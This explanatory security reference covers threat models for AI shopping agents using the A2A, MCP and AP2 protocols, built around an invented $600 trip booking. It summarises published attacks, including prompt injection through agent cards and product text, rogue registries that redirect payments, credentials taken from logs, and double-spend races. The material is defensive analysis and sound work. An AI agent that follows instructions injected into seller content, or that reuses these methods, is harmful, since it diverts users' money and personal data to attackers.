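# Threat Models for Agentic Commerce: Principals, Trust Boundaries and Transitive Trust

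## How an AI agent buys something for a person

Agentic commerce is buying, selling or paying in which an AI agent chooses or carries out some of the steps for a person or a firm. The agent is a program built around a language model. It takes a goal in ordinary words, looks for sellers, compares their offers, and can often place the order and pay. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a security analysis of three platforms, lists the work that such a platform automates: finding providers through a registry or marketplace, negotiating and signing contracts, transferring money, and coordinating with other agents. Much of this happens on computers that neither the customer nor the maker of the customer's agent controls. The security problem is how far the agent can rely on what those computers send it.

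People already use agents for such errands. Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* describes a venture capitalist who asked Instinct, a popular consumer agent, to look up hotels on Booking.com. The agent also offered to fill in the booking form. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. In late October, PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that Royal Bank of Canada, one of the country's largest banks, would no longer let third-party personal agents access its online banking directly.

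On 22 September 2026 NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint warning about agentic commerce, together with principles for developing it (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks wanted to enable agentic commerce and said their customers were enthusiastic about it, but they thought the technology was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protection. Customers feared that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and did not know whom to turn to afterwards. The banks singled out agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want sellers and banks to know when an agent takes part in a transaction,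 and they want more openness about how agents decide.

Banks have a stake in which payment methods win, and the warning, as The Express Tribune reports it, is based on risks and customers' worries rather than counted losses. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes one demand that bears directly on security, an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would help settle disputes but would not necessarily expose fraud. In a business-trip scenario that Louck describes, an agent sends the user's payment to an attacker and still leaves valid signatures and a normal-looking log. Following one purchase from start to finish shows how this is possible.

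### A trip for at most $600

Suppose a traveller in Boston asks an agent to book a return flight to Chicago and two nights in a hotel, for at most $600. The traveller and the sellers are invented, but they use real protocols.

The agent that receives the request is the orchestrator: it acts for the traveller, finds services and delegates work to them. Its language model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is the text it reads before producing its next output. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) explains that software around the model combines the user's request with instructions, profile data, memory and relevant material from third parties, and passes all of it to the model. The model then produces text, which may be a reply to the user or may include a tool call, a request for the software to act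 by searching the web, querying a database or running a script. At the start of the trip, the context holds only text from the traveller or the company behind the agent: the developer's instructions, the request with its $600 limit, and perhaps a note that the traveller likes aisle seats.

The orchestrator now needs an agent that sells trips. Its model writes a tool call, and the software sends a search for flight and hotel booking to a registry, a directory where providers list their agents. A common format for tool calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes MCP as a standard layer through which AI applications reach outside services such as data sources and predefined functions. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The descriptions normally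 go into the model's context so that it can choose a tool, and the tool's results are then added to the same context. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* documents a working registry that accepts descriptions of both agents and MCP tools, validates the uploaded files against open specifications and indexes them for search. This validation catches badly formed files but cannot distinguish an honest travel agency from a fake one.

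The search returns several agent cards from the registry. The cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for messages between agents that Google launched in April 2025. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a card as a machine-readable document in which a remote agent publishes its identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), describes three other objects. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the orchestrator sees the card, the messages and the task's progress, but not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is the main difference from MCP. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends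 using the two together, with MCP for tools that have well-defined inputs and outputs and A2A for other agents. Version 1.0 of A2A was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

The cards matter for security because the model reads them. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a name, a description and a set of skills among the required fields, and a digital signature among the optional ones. The provider writes the description as free text, and Ghumare says the sample requests in a card are closer to product copy than to documentation. Once the orchestrator loads the cards, advertising from strangers is in the same context as the traveller's $600 limit, including advertising from providers the orchestrator will turn down. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of agent-card security, places the trust boundary that matters at this point,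 before the orchestrator has sent any remote agent a message.

The model picks a booking agent. The orchestrator sends it an A2A message with the cities, the dates and the budget, although it would be wiser to withhold the budget. The booking agent opens a task, queries airlines and hotels in ways the orchestrator cannot see, perhaps through its own MCP calls, and returns an artifact listing flights, a hotel, a total of $540 and some conditions. That text is also added to the context. The orchestrator then returns to the registry for a payment agent, reads another batch of cards, chooses an agent and asks it to arrange the payment. The payment agent replies with the amount due and the account that should receive it, and this reply is added to the context too.

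The payment step involves a third protocol, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which extends A2A and MCP to handle proof of authorisation. Its designers argue that today's payment systems assume a human is using a trusted website or app. When an agent pays, a merchant cannot easily tell whether the customer authorised this purchase, whether the request matches what the customer meant, or who is responsible for a mistake. AP2 relies mainly on the mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised an agent to buy or pay.

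When the traveller is at the screen, a purchase under AP2 goes roughly as follows. The booking agent, acting as the merchant, signs the cart to commit to fulfilling it. The orchestrator, which the protocol calls the shopping agent, presents the flights, the hotel and the $540 on a trusted surface, a part of the interface that both sides rely on to obtain informed consent. The traveller's approval produces the signed mandate. A credential provider checks that the agent is allowed to use the means of payment, then supplies it. The merchant's payment processor, here the payment agent, handles the charge, and the card issuer approves or declines it. Any of these firms can pause the purchase to require extra confirmation from the traveller. The result goes back to the orchestrator and becomes the last piece of outside text in its context.

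AP2 also lets the traveller approve a purchase in advance, without being present when it happens. Its example is a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale and will pay at most $1,000. The agent repeats its understanding of the order, the user confirms it and authenticates, and the signed mandate then contains conditions instead of a finished cart. For the trip, these could be the route, the dates and the $600 ceiling. The orchestrator pays once it judges that an offer meets the conditions, so the model's interpretation of the offer matters more because nobody checks the cart before payment.

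### Terms from security

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what each attacker controls, what the defenders assume and what the model excludes. Louck, for instance, excludes attackers who can break the underlying cryptography, take over a whole platform or physically access the machines.

The principals in a threat model are the parties that hold their own authority and that an analyst can trust or distrust separately. Louck uses four: the user, the orchestrator, the service agents (here the booking agent and the payment agent) and the platform of registries, marketplaces, payment services and message channels that they share. A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes from one party's control to another's and somebody should check it. In the example, one boundary lies between the registry's answer and the orchestrator's context, and another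 between the traveller's approval and the merchant.

Prompt injection makes the first of those boundaries hard to enforce. A conventional program can keep commands and data separate, but a language model reads the traveller's instructions and a seller's description as one continuous text. An attacker can therefore put text where the model will read it and hope the model follows it as an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages an inbox and mistakes a command in somebody's email for a request from its user. They also repeat a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A shopping agent can hardly avoid this combination, because it needs the traveller's details, has to read what sellers write and must send orders.

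The defences in this field rely heavily on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of an agent card completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To create a digital signature for a message *m*, the sender computes its hash *H(m)* and uses a private key to derive a signature *s* from it. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute *H(m)* and check whether *s* is valid for it. The signature is valid only if someone with that private key signed that exact message.

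The test is useful only if the reader has the right public key, and a fake travel agency can generate keys as easily as a real one. A decentralised identifier (DID) is cryptographically linked to its holder's public keys. Software looks up the DID, obtains a document with the current keys, and uses them to check the signature. In the variant Louck tests, the holder hosts this document on the web, so the identifier is only as trustworthy as the holder's control of the site.

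### Who sent it, and is it true?

It is easy to read too much into a successful signature check. In the earlier example, the payment agent's reply asks the orchestrator to send $540 to a particular account. A signature on that reply can establish both authentication (who sent it) and integrity (that nobody altered it on the way), but only if no one else has the sender's private key. As Louck notes, a signature from a stolen key verifies like any other.

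Authorisation, which is separate from identity, determines whether a sender may do what it requests. The payment agent may be the company its card describes and still have no right to decide which account receives the booking agent's money. The orchestrator has permission to spend up to $600 on a trip to Chicago, but not to add a year of travel insurance. Confusing identity with permission is common in practice. In 13 of Louck's 33 findings, the largest class, a platform has some form of authentication but does not enforce the limits on what a caller may do.

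A signature does not show that the content is true. If the booking agent signs a statement that the hotel is beside the station, the signature proves that the booking agent made the statement, but the hotel may still be an hour away or not exist. An attacker can exploit this without forging anything. *We Have All the Cards* describes a malicious provider who registers a cheap domain and publishes a deceptive card there from the first day, without breaking into anything. If that provider signs the card, it passes the checks on origin and integrity, because the provider did write it and nobody has changed it.

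The same gap remains when the signed object is a payment authorisation. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026), a design study, cites prompt-injection experiments on AP2-style shopping agents in which the cryptographic records did not protect the model's context from malicious product content. A mandate can show that the traveller approved $540 for a certain hotel. If a false description led the model to recommend that hotel, the mandate is still valid and the traveller still loses the money. The $600 limit caps the loss, but checking whether the room exists requires another source, such as the hotel or earlier guests.

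## The four parties and the boundaries between them

Anyone who confirms that a hotel exists may also be careless or dishonest, so Louck's threat model starts with four principals: the user, orchestrator, service agent and platform. Louck places a trust boundary between each pair but does not describe the boundaries individually.

### What each party holds and can lose

The traveller owns the card and is the source of all authority in the purchase. The traveller can set the limit, refuse a cart and dispute a charge, but sees very little of what happens between the request and the approval screen. During that time, the traveller relies on the orchestrator to describe offers accurately and on the payment service to release card details only to an agent authorised to use them. If either fails, the traveller can lose money. The failure can also expose a home address or passport number, which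 a refund does not undo.

The orchestrator has only the authority others give it. It has permission to spend up to $600 on this trip, the personal details needed to book it, and any credentials the platform has issued for the session. With these it can search, choose a seller, delegate work and start a payment. It depends on the registry for the list of sellers, on the sellers for prices and conditions, and on the payment service for confirmation that a charge went through. The orchestrator has no money of its own, so the traveller bears the loss from a bad purchase unless the company behind the orchestrator refunds it.

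Louck allows the service agent to be hostile from the start. The agent writes its own card and messages, sets its prices and names the account to be paid. An honest travel agency has the same powers, but it also depends on the registry to list it under its own name and keep impostors from using that name, and on the payment service to report correctly that money has arrived. If an impostor copies its card, the agency loses the sale and may still get the complaint. If the payment service accepts one payment twice, the agency may issue two sets of tickets for the price of one.

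The platform consists of several services, which may belong to different companies. The registry determines which cards the orchestrator sees, the message channel carries requests and often logs them, and the payment service records what has already been spent. Each service must identify its callers, and the registry must accept much of what providers write about themselves without verifying it. The platform can also lose money. Louck tested CoralOS, an open-source server through which agents find, message and pay one another. CoralOS passes on a client's choice of language model without checking it against the model the operator configured. In Louck's test, the substituted model cost the operator about 10.4 times as much per request.

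### Six boundaries

The four parties form six pairs, and the table below describes the boundary between each pair for the $600 trip. The table is this reference's own work, although several of its checks follow repairs recommended in Louck's *AIP-Bench* (2026), a set of 16 attack scenarios.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiver should check | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
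| User and orchestrator | The request, the $600 limit and the approval; in return, a proposed cart | The request comes from the account holder, and the cart on the approval screen is the one the agent will pay for | A stranger spends the traveller's money, or the traveller approves one trip and pays for another |
| User and service agent | The traveller's name and travel details; in return, the seller's terms and the tickets | The seller is the company it appears to be and has committed itself to the terms on the screen | The traveller deals with the wrong company, which now has the traveller's personal details |
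| User and platform | Card details, logins and permissions for the agent; in return, receipts | An agent that asks for a payment method may act for this particular user | Somebody else's agent obtains the traveller's payment details |
| Orchestrator and service agent | The task, dates and perhaps the budget; in return, offers and a payment account | The reply comes unaltered from the expected sender, the sender may name that account, and the price is within the limit | The orchestrator accepts an impostor's offer or sends $540 to the wrong account |
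| Orchestrator and platform | Searches, session credentials and payment requests; in return, agent cards and payment results | The cards come from the providers they name, the caller is the agent it claims to be, and each payment authorisation works only once | A fake agency joins the shortlist, a stranger takes over the session, or the traveller pays twice |
| Service agent and platform | Agent cards, account details and charge requests; in return, listings and confirmations of payment | The provider controls the business and the account it registers, and the party requesting a charge has permission to do so | An impostor trades under a real agency's name, or the seller delivers without receiving the money |

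A missing check often harms a party that could not have run it. When the payment agent names an account for the $540, the orchestrator can verify the signature on the message, but it cannot tell from the account number who owns the account. The payment service, or a bank behind it, has to establish ownership when the seller registers. The user's boundary with the platform poses a similar problem, because the traveller is usually absent when a request crosses it. *AIP-Bench* describes a sample credentials service for AP2 that accepts a user's email address from an agent's message without checking that the agent may act for that user.

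The table's six rows omit some of the trip's boundaries. The booking agent and the payment agent are both service agents in Louck's scheme, so the table has no row for the boundary between them. Yet the payment agent tells the orchestrator where to send the booking agent's money, and checking that destination would protect the booking agent. The table also omits boundaries within the platform, such as one between a registry run by one company and a payment service run by another. An analyst who notices these gaps can add rows for them without changing the four roles.

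### Three kinds of attacker

Louck defines attackers by their powers. A rogue service controls everything it serves, so it can write any description, quote any price and name any account, but it cannot forge another party's signature. On the trip, it could be the booking agent, the payment agent or the registry itself. It therefore threatens the orchestrator's boundaries with service agents and with the platform, since the orchestrator takes in outside text at both. It can also cross the boundary between service agent and platform by registering a misleading card. An attacker who diverts the registry's internet traffic to another machine gains the same power over the answers without having to run a real registry. A rogue service cannot contact the traveller directly, but its text may still reach them. If the orchestrator repeats a false hotel description on the approval screen, the traveller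 is likely to take it for the agent's own finding.

An observer reads traffic or logs and changes nothing. Encrypting the connection protects requests only in transit. The receiving computer decrypts each one and may then write parts of it to a log. The observer could be a contractor who maintains the message channel, or an outsider who has obtained its log files. They might learn from the trip details when the traveller's home will be empty. A credential in the log is more dangerous, because an observer who copies it can become an active attacker by sending requests in the orchestrator's name. The boundaries most exposed to an observer are those between the platform and the other parties, because the platform carries the messages and keeps the logs.

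The third attacker is a client that sends simultaneous requests, which requires neither false content nor anyone's secrets. Suppose the payment service reads a remaining budget of $600, approves a $540 charge and only then records that $60 is left. If two such requests arrive close enough together, the service can read $600 for both and approve $1,080 in charges. To prevent this, the service has to check and update the budget in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The attack takes place at the boundary between the payment service and the orchestrator or a service agent. A dishonest buyer could use it to try to get two bookings for one payment, while a dishonest seller could try to collect two payments for one booking.

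This client's power depends on timing and on how the operator runs the service. Louck reproduced how AP2's sample software records used payment tokens, then tried to use the same token twice in 200 trials per configuration. With one server process, the attempt never succeeded. With two processes, it succeeded in 30% of trials when verification took 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when it took 2 milliseconds, and in all trials when Louck made the two requests start together. A small shop with a single process could have the flaw for years without losing anything, then begin losing money when it adds a second process to handle more customers.

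One attacker may have several of these powers. Louck demonstrates a payment hijack that uses a rogue registry, a credential from a log and a rogue server that supplies the payment address. None of the three attackers starts out in control of the orchestrator, so in Louck's model it can go wrong only because of something it received or something another party stole. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), by contrast, includes a legitimate agent that an attacker has manipulated or taken over.

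### An earlier model of the message channel

In a related earlier paper, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared A2A with two other protocols for messages between agents: ACP, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CORAL, the protocol behind CoralOS. They assumed a partly trustworthy network with four kinds of attacker: rogue agents, man-in-the-middle attackers who intercept and alter messages, prompt injectors, and intermediaries who deliver messages faithfully but read them on the way. The attackers wanted to steal data, tamper with messages or take a service down. The study excluded physical access and full compromise of the language model.

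The 2025 attackers correspond only roughly to those of 2026. The rogue agent has become the rogue service, a wider category that includes registries, and the curious intermediary has become the observer, who can now also read logs. The man in the middle has no single successor, because Louck's observer only reads, while someone who diverts traffic and answers in the registry's place has the powers of a rogue service. Prompt injection, previously a separate kind of attacker, is now one of the things a rogue service can do with its text. The client that sends simultaneous requests is largely new. The 2025 threat model mentions race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order in which requests are processed, but the study did not test whether a payment could go through twice or audit CORAL's payment contracts.

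Louck and colleagues relied on published literature for A2A. They built their own simulation of ACP, with deliberately incomplete signature checks, and attacked the official CORAL server, running 50 trials on each. The CORAL server did not verify clients' keys, so in all 50 trials a client with a valid session identifier but the wrong key could connect and read the session's messages. The server also did not check that a connecting agent belonged to the session or limit the creation of new sessions. But it rejected every altered or replayed message and never leaked one session's data into another.

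Those rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the server refused messages that did not belong to an open connection and the researchers had sent theirs from outside one. For ethical and technical reasons they did not intercept live traffic, so their experiments did not test the man in the middle included in their threat model. An attacker who first joined a session through the missing key check might get past this defence too. Louck and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

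They also rank the protocols by an exposure score, which is the number of confirmed weaknesses plus half the number of partial ones. A2A scores 12, ACP scores 9 (6 confirmed, 6 partial) and CORAL scores 7 (5 confirmed, 4 partial). The scores are a poor guide to which protocol is safest, because one comes from a reading of the literature, one from a deliberately weakened simulation and one from a real server. The individual failures on the CORAL server are much better evidence, because anyone with the same version could repeat the tests.

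Records in two public databases of software flaws appear to describe the same three failures. OSV's *CVE-2026-30968* (2026) covers the missing membership check, and OSV's *CVE-2026-30969* (2026) covers the session identifier that was enough to join. NVD's *CVE-2026-30970* covers the creation of sessions, though it lists the cause as weak authentication, while the study attributed the failure to the lack of a limit. All three records give version 1.1.0 as the repaired release. Louck's 2026 analysis used versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 and still reports eleven findings on CoralOS. The earlier repairs concerned who may connect and open sessions, so they could not stop a registry that connects properly from sending false agent descriptions.

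### Testing the exclusions

Louck's exclusions of broken cryptography, full platform compromise and physical access are not equally justified. Studies commonly assume sound cryptography, and *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), a study of AP2, does too. This assumption strengthens Louck's attack results, because the attacks work even if nobody can forge a signature. They succeed where the software doesn't require a signature or skips some other check. The repairs depend much more on the assumption. The signature check that Louck proposes for registry answers uses elliptic-curve cryptography, and the argument that nobody can forge an answer assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

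Events in December 2026 make that harder to take for granted. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. In these statements,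 neither the agencies nor the companies said that elliptic-curve signatures are safe.

A thief is unlikely to use such a discovery to steal $540. But a mandate is also evidence in disputes, which may come months after the trip. If somebody has learned to forge signatures by then, the signature alone no longer proves what the traveller approved. A dated copy held by an independent party would help, as would software that lets a platform change its signature method without rebuilding the rest of its system.

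The exclusion of full platform compromise is harder to apply, because the registry is part of the platform and the model also treats a hostile registry as a form of rogue service. "Full" compromise most sensibly means that an attacker controls the registry, the message channel and the payment service together. If three companies run these services for the trip, one can be dishonest while the other two still do their checks. But if one company runs all three on the same servers, an attacker who takes over the registry may also gain control of the other two, in which case the model no longer covers the purchase.

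"Hostile registry" also covers two situations that need different remedies. An attacker who only diverts the registry's traffic does not have its signing key, so a signature check would expose the fraud. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who has stolen the key, can sign false cards that pass the check, so the traveller would still depend on the real registry. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* states more clearly what it trusts. It trusts one named component, which validates requests for the merchant, and excludes a compromise of that component from its scope by treating it as a compromise of the payment infrastructure. Louck's exclusion would be easier to apply if it also named the trusted parts of the platform.

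Ruling out physical access is reasonable for a registry in a guarded data centre, but less so for the traveller's phone. A thief who can unlock the phone may be able to approve a purchase, and the approval would pass every later check as genuine. Software on the same machine is also a threat. Louck found that uAgents, Fetch.ai's agent software, stores private keys unencrypted in an ordinary file, which another program on the computer could read without physical access. Louck groups this flaw with other exposed credentials, although an observer of traffic and logs would not normally see the file. Anyone who applies the model to an orchestrator on a personal computer should add an attacker who can read local files.

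## Other ways to divide the system, and how deployment moves the boundaries

Suppose two things go wrong on the Chicago trip. The registry lists a fake agency under a real one's name, and the approval screen shows the traveller $540 but sends a larger amount to be signed. An analyst who works from Louck's four principals will look for the first fault, because the registry belongs to one of those principals. The false screen is easier to miss, because it sits between the user and the orchestrator and is not itself a principal. AP2's designers divided the same purchase differently, and an analyst who starts from their list is likely to catch the false screen and overlook the registry.

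### AP2's five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification released in April 2026, divides a purchase by responsibility, above all by who must verify what. The shopping agent builds the order and carries out the purchase. The merchant is responsible for prices and stock, and verifies that the agent is approved to buy those particular items. The credential provider verifies that the agent may use the payment method, and the merchant payment processor verifies that the payment credential covers this particular checkout. The trusted surface obtains the user's consent before anyone signs a mandate.

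In Louck's terms, the shopping agent is the orchestrator, and the merchant and payment processor are service agents, although a processor shared by many sellers could equally count as part of the platform. The credential provider is one of the platform's payment services. The trusted surface, which in practice belongs to whoever made the traveller's app or phone, has no counterpart among the four principals. AP2 has no role for the user, the registry or the message channel. It leaves catalogues and the messages between roles to other protocols, so none of its five roles is responsible for checking that an agent card comes from the provider it names.

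AP2 also sorts the roles by whether a language model handles their communication. The shopping agent is expected to use one, the trusted surface must not, and the other three roles may. In every role, deterministic code must do the verification. Under AP2, standard web security is enough between two roles without language models. If either role has a model, the agent is treated as a potential attacker and the messages need protection against tampering.

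This puts the boundary where a language model begins, which may not be where one company's control ends. AP2 lets a single company play several roles, or all five, and lets any role delegate its duties. A single break-in might then defeat several checks, as with a platform run by one company. An analyst can use the list of roles to see which checks the purchase needs, but has to find out who runs each role to know how many of those checks are independent.

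### Who means harm, and through what

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of the system from the people who might misuse them. Its threat model of AP2 v0.2 describes each threat by the actor who starts it, the surface where that actor can affect security, the capability the attack requires and the actor's goal. The four actors are the user, the merchant, the developers and operators, and the external attacker. Seven of the eleven surfaces are components. Six come from AP2's five roles, which include the approval screen, because the merchant is split into a language-model agent and an ordinary back-end system. The seventh is the registry. The other four surfaces are the A2A channel, the MCP channel, the signed records and the outside knowledge that agents read.

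Aviv and colleagues' model assigns intentions only to actors. It treats a shopping agent or a registry as a surface, and attributes any malicious behaviour to whoever operates or compromises it. If the orchestrator sends $540 to the wrong account, for example, its developer may have shipped a back door, a seller's text may have misled it, an outsider may have taken over the computer, or the traveller may have altered the software to dispute the charge later. Calling the orchestrator malicious would fit all four cases but wouldn't help anyone choose a remedy. The same approach separates a dishonest registry operator from an outsider who diverts the registry's traffic, whereas Louck's model groups the two together. When actors collude, the analyst combines their capabilities.

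The list includes the user because customers can cheat too. AP2 gives merchants signed evidence of what a user approved, which they need mainly because some users will deny having approved anything. The dishonest user in the study may also tamper with stored credentials. Such a user holds their own signing key and, if the shopping agent runs on their computer, controls its memory and files. In one demonstration, a person with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. AP2's reference implementation lets that agent fill in the risk information that accompanies a mandate, and no verifier checks where the information came from. The payment firms may then accept a false statement that an extra identity check has already taken place. Aviv and colleagues propose that these firms accept risk information only if it is inside the signed mandate or signed by an authorised source.

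Developers and operators are on the list because every check runs in code that somebody wrote and somebody else may operate. A malicious developer or operator could weaken the verification code, steal keys or ship a compromised release. The study assumes that implementations follow all of AP2's rules for cryptography and message formats, which is hard to reconcile with a developer who can weaken the verification code. Analysts using the model should probably apply that assumption only to honest developers.

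The resulting catalogue has 48 threats in five families. Thirteen concern the software suppliers and discovery services that AP2 relies on, and ten concern manipulation of what the agents read. Nine involve signatures attributed to the wrong authority, and another nine involve a mismatch between what the user authorised and the state of the transaction. The last seven concern missing or misleading evidence about who was responsible. Some of these arise long after the purchase, for example when a rule on personal data requires the deletion of records needed in a dispute.

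Eight threats reach the study's High band in at least one kind of deployment:

- poisoned context before signing
- manipulated inputs to tools
- confusion about which role is calling a shared component
- drift in a sub-agent's instructions from one software release to the next
- a silent downgrade to an older version of AP2
- confusion between tools on different servers
- false risk information
- failure to keep merchants' data apart at a shared payment service

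The researchers demonstrated all eight attacks on a testbed they built, because no complete AP2 deployment was publicly available. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how many real shops are exposed.

### Five arrangements of the same protocol

AP2 lets companies decide how to arrange agents, tools and merchants. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five architectures, and count an arrangement as separate only if it exposes at least one threat the others do not.

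In the simplest deployment, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent over A2A, and the credential provider and payment processor are separate. This matches Google's sample software for purchases with the user present. There is no MCP server, and outside text influences the order mainly through the merchant's messages.

The second arrangement gives each side its own MCP server. The boundary between buyer and seller stays where it was, but each agent now also has a boundary with its tools. Because the two servers share no data or credentials, compromising the orchestrator's server does not by itself give an attacker control of the seller's.

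The third replaces each agent with a team. The traveller's side might have one sub-agent to monitor prices, one to buy and one to handle consent, all under an orchestrator. The purchase looks the same from outside, but every message between sub-agents crosses a boundary that the four-principal model does not show, and a misled sub-agent can mislead the rest. The catalogue also includes chains of sub-agents in which each step is valid but the combined result exceeds what the user meant.

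A marketplace changes the system more. Suppose the traveller's agent deals with a travel marketplace, which chooses the airline, the hotel and perhaps an agency in between, adds its fees and presents a single offer of $540 under its own name. The mandate names the marketplace. If the hotel room does not exist, the signed records prove who took the order but not who supplied the false description. The marketplace is both platform and service agent, so the boundary between those two principals lies inside its systems, and neither the traveller nor the orchestrator can tell whether anyone checks it.

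This arrangement may still benefit the traveller, because the orchestrator has only one counterpart to authenticate and a reputable marketplace may vet its sellers and refund customers. But the traveller then relies on the marketplace's policies, which AP2's signatures do not enforce. Aviv and colleagues put the marketplace operator and the hidden sellers in the same class of actor and distinguish them by the back-end system affected. Listing the operator and sellers separately would be better if the concern is a marketplace that cheats its own sellers.

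The records of a payment service shared by many merchants can similarly omit the people behind a transaction. In another of the study's demonstrations, the service stores approvals without recording which merchant each belongs to. One merchant can then obtain a payment credential issued for a rival's customer, and the log shows only that the service released it. The service doesn't check that the merchant making the request is the one for whom it created the approval.

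In the fifth arrangement, the buyer and seller still exchange A2A messages, but they use the same MCP server, so some of the information in those messages comes from a common source. Suppose the booking agent quotes a fare and the orchestrator looks it up separately. A match is normally some evidence that the fare is right, but if both figures come from the shared server, a single false entry can make them match. An attacker who compromises that server may influence both sides of the purchase.

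Sharing a server can also weaken the traveller's bargaining position. The orchestrator may have withheld the $600 limit from the booking agent but sent it to the tool server in a search. If the server does not separate its users' data, the seller may learn how much the traveller will pay. The operator can reduce this risk by separating the two sides' data and authenticating every caller, but the orchestrator would still need a second source to check the fare.

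### Scoring a threat

To rank the threats, Aviv and colleagues use the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It averages two numbers between 0 and 10. The first is the base score from CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and reflects how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how much damage results. The second is the sum of ten factors that might make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, tool use, memory and interaction with other agents. Each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

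score = (CVSS base score + sum of agent factors) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

The researchers set threat maturity to 0.97 throughout because they were assessing demonstrations rather than attacks seen in production. They set mitigation to 1, meaning no defences.

Take poisoned context before signing, as when false text in a catalogue influences the order. Its CVSS base score is 8.3. Five factors count half: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity and interaction between agents. Four count fully: unpredictability, planning, awareness of context and opacity. The tenth, self-modification, counts as 0. The factors add up to 6.5, so the score is

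(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2,

which falls in the High band of 7.0 to 8.9.

The arrangement of agents can change a threat's score. Mandate replay, the reuse of a valid authorisation, has a base score of 8.9. With a single shopping agent, its factors add up to 4.0 and the score is 6.3. With several agents, one authorisation can go to all of them at once, so the factor for interaction between agents rises from 0 to 1. This raises the sum to 5.0 and the score to 6.7. Both scores are in the Medium band, so a reader who sees only the bands will not notice the difference.

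Replay also has a higher base score than poisoned context but ranks lower, because the formula gives the agent factors half the weight. A flaw with the maximum base score of 10 and no agent factors would score 10/2 × 0.97, or about 4.9. To reach the High band, it would need at least 4.5 points from the agent factors. A conventional theft of signing keys could therefore rank below a much less damaging flaw that involves a language model. A company deciding what to repair first should look at the base score separately and also consider the money at stake and how often such attacks occur, neither of which enters this ranking.

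### Testing the scores and the catalogue

One person assigned the published scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight others, four from universities and four from industry, to apply the same rules. Each rated 15 of 25 selected threats. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the agent factors without calculating a score, and the researchers worked out the severity band from their answers. The band matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

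Two statistics that correct for chance agreement gave less uniform results. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984 out of a maximum of 1, but it gives substantial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.520 to 0.978. The width of the bands also makes agreement easier, since raters can differ on several factors and still both rate a threat Medium, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9. The test is good evidence that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but nobody compared the scores with real losses, so it does not show that a threat scored 7.2 will cost anyone more than one scored 6.7.

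The researchers tested the catalogue against STRIDE, an older method for checking each of a system's components and data flows to see whether an attacker could impersonate someone, tamper with data, deny an action, expose information, interrupt the service or gain extra privileges. They used STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model applies the method, and ran it once for each architecture. A second language model compared the resulting 124 threat scenarios with the catalogue, and the researchers reviewed the matches it proposed. The scenarios fully covered 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Every scenario matched a threat already in the catalogue.

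STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven accountability threats, but only one of the nine in which a verifier attributes a signature to the wrong authority. A method that examines one component at a time may be less effective at finding accountability threats, because every component can work as designed while nobody records who the real seller was.

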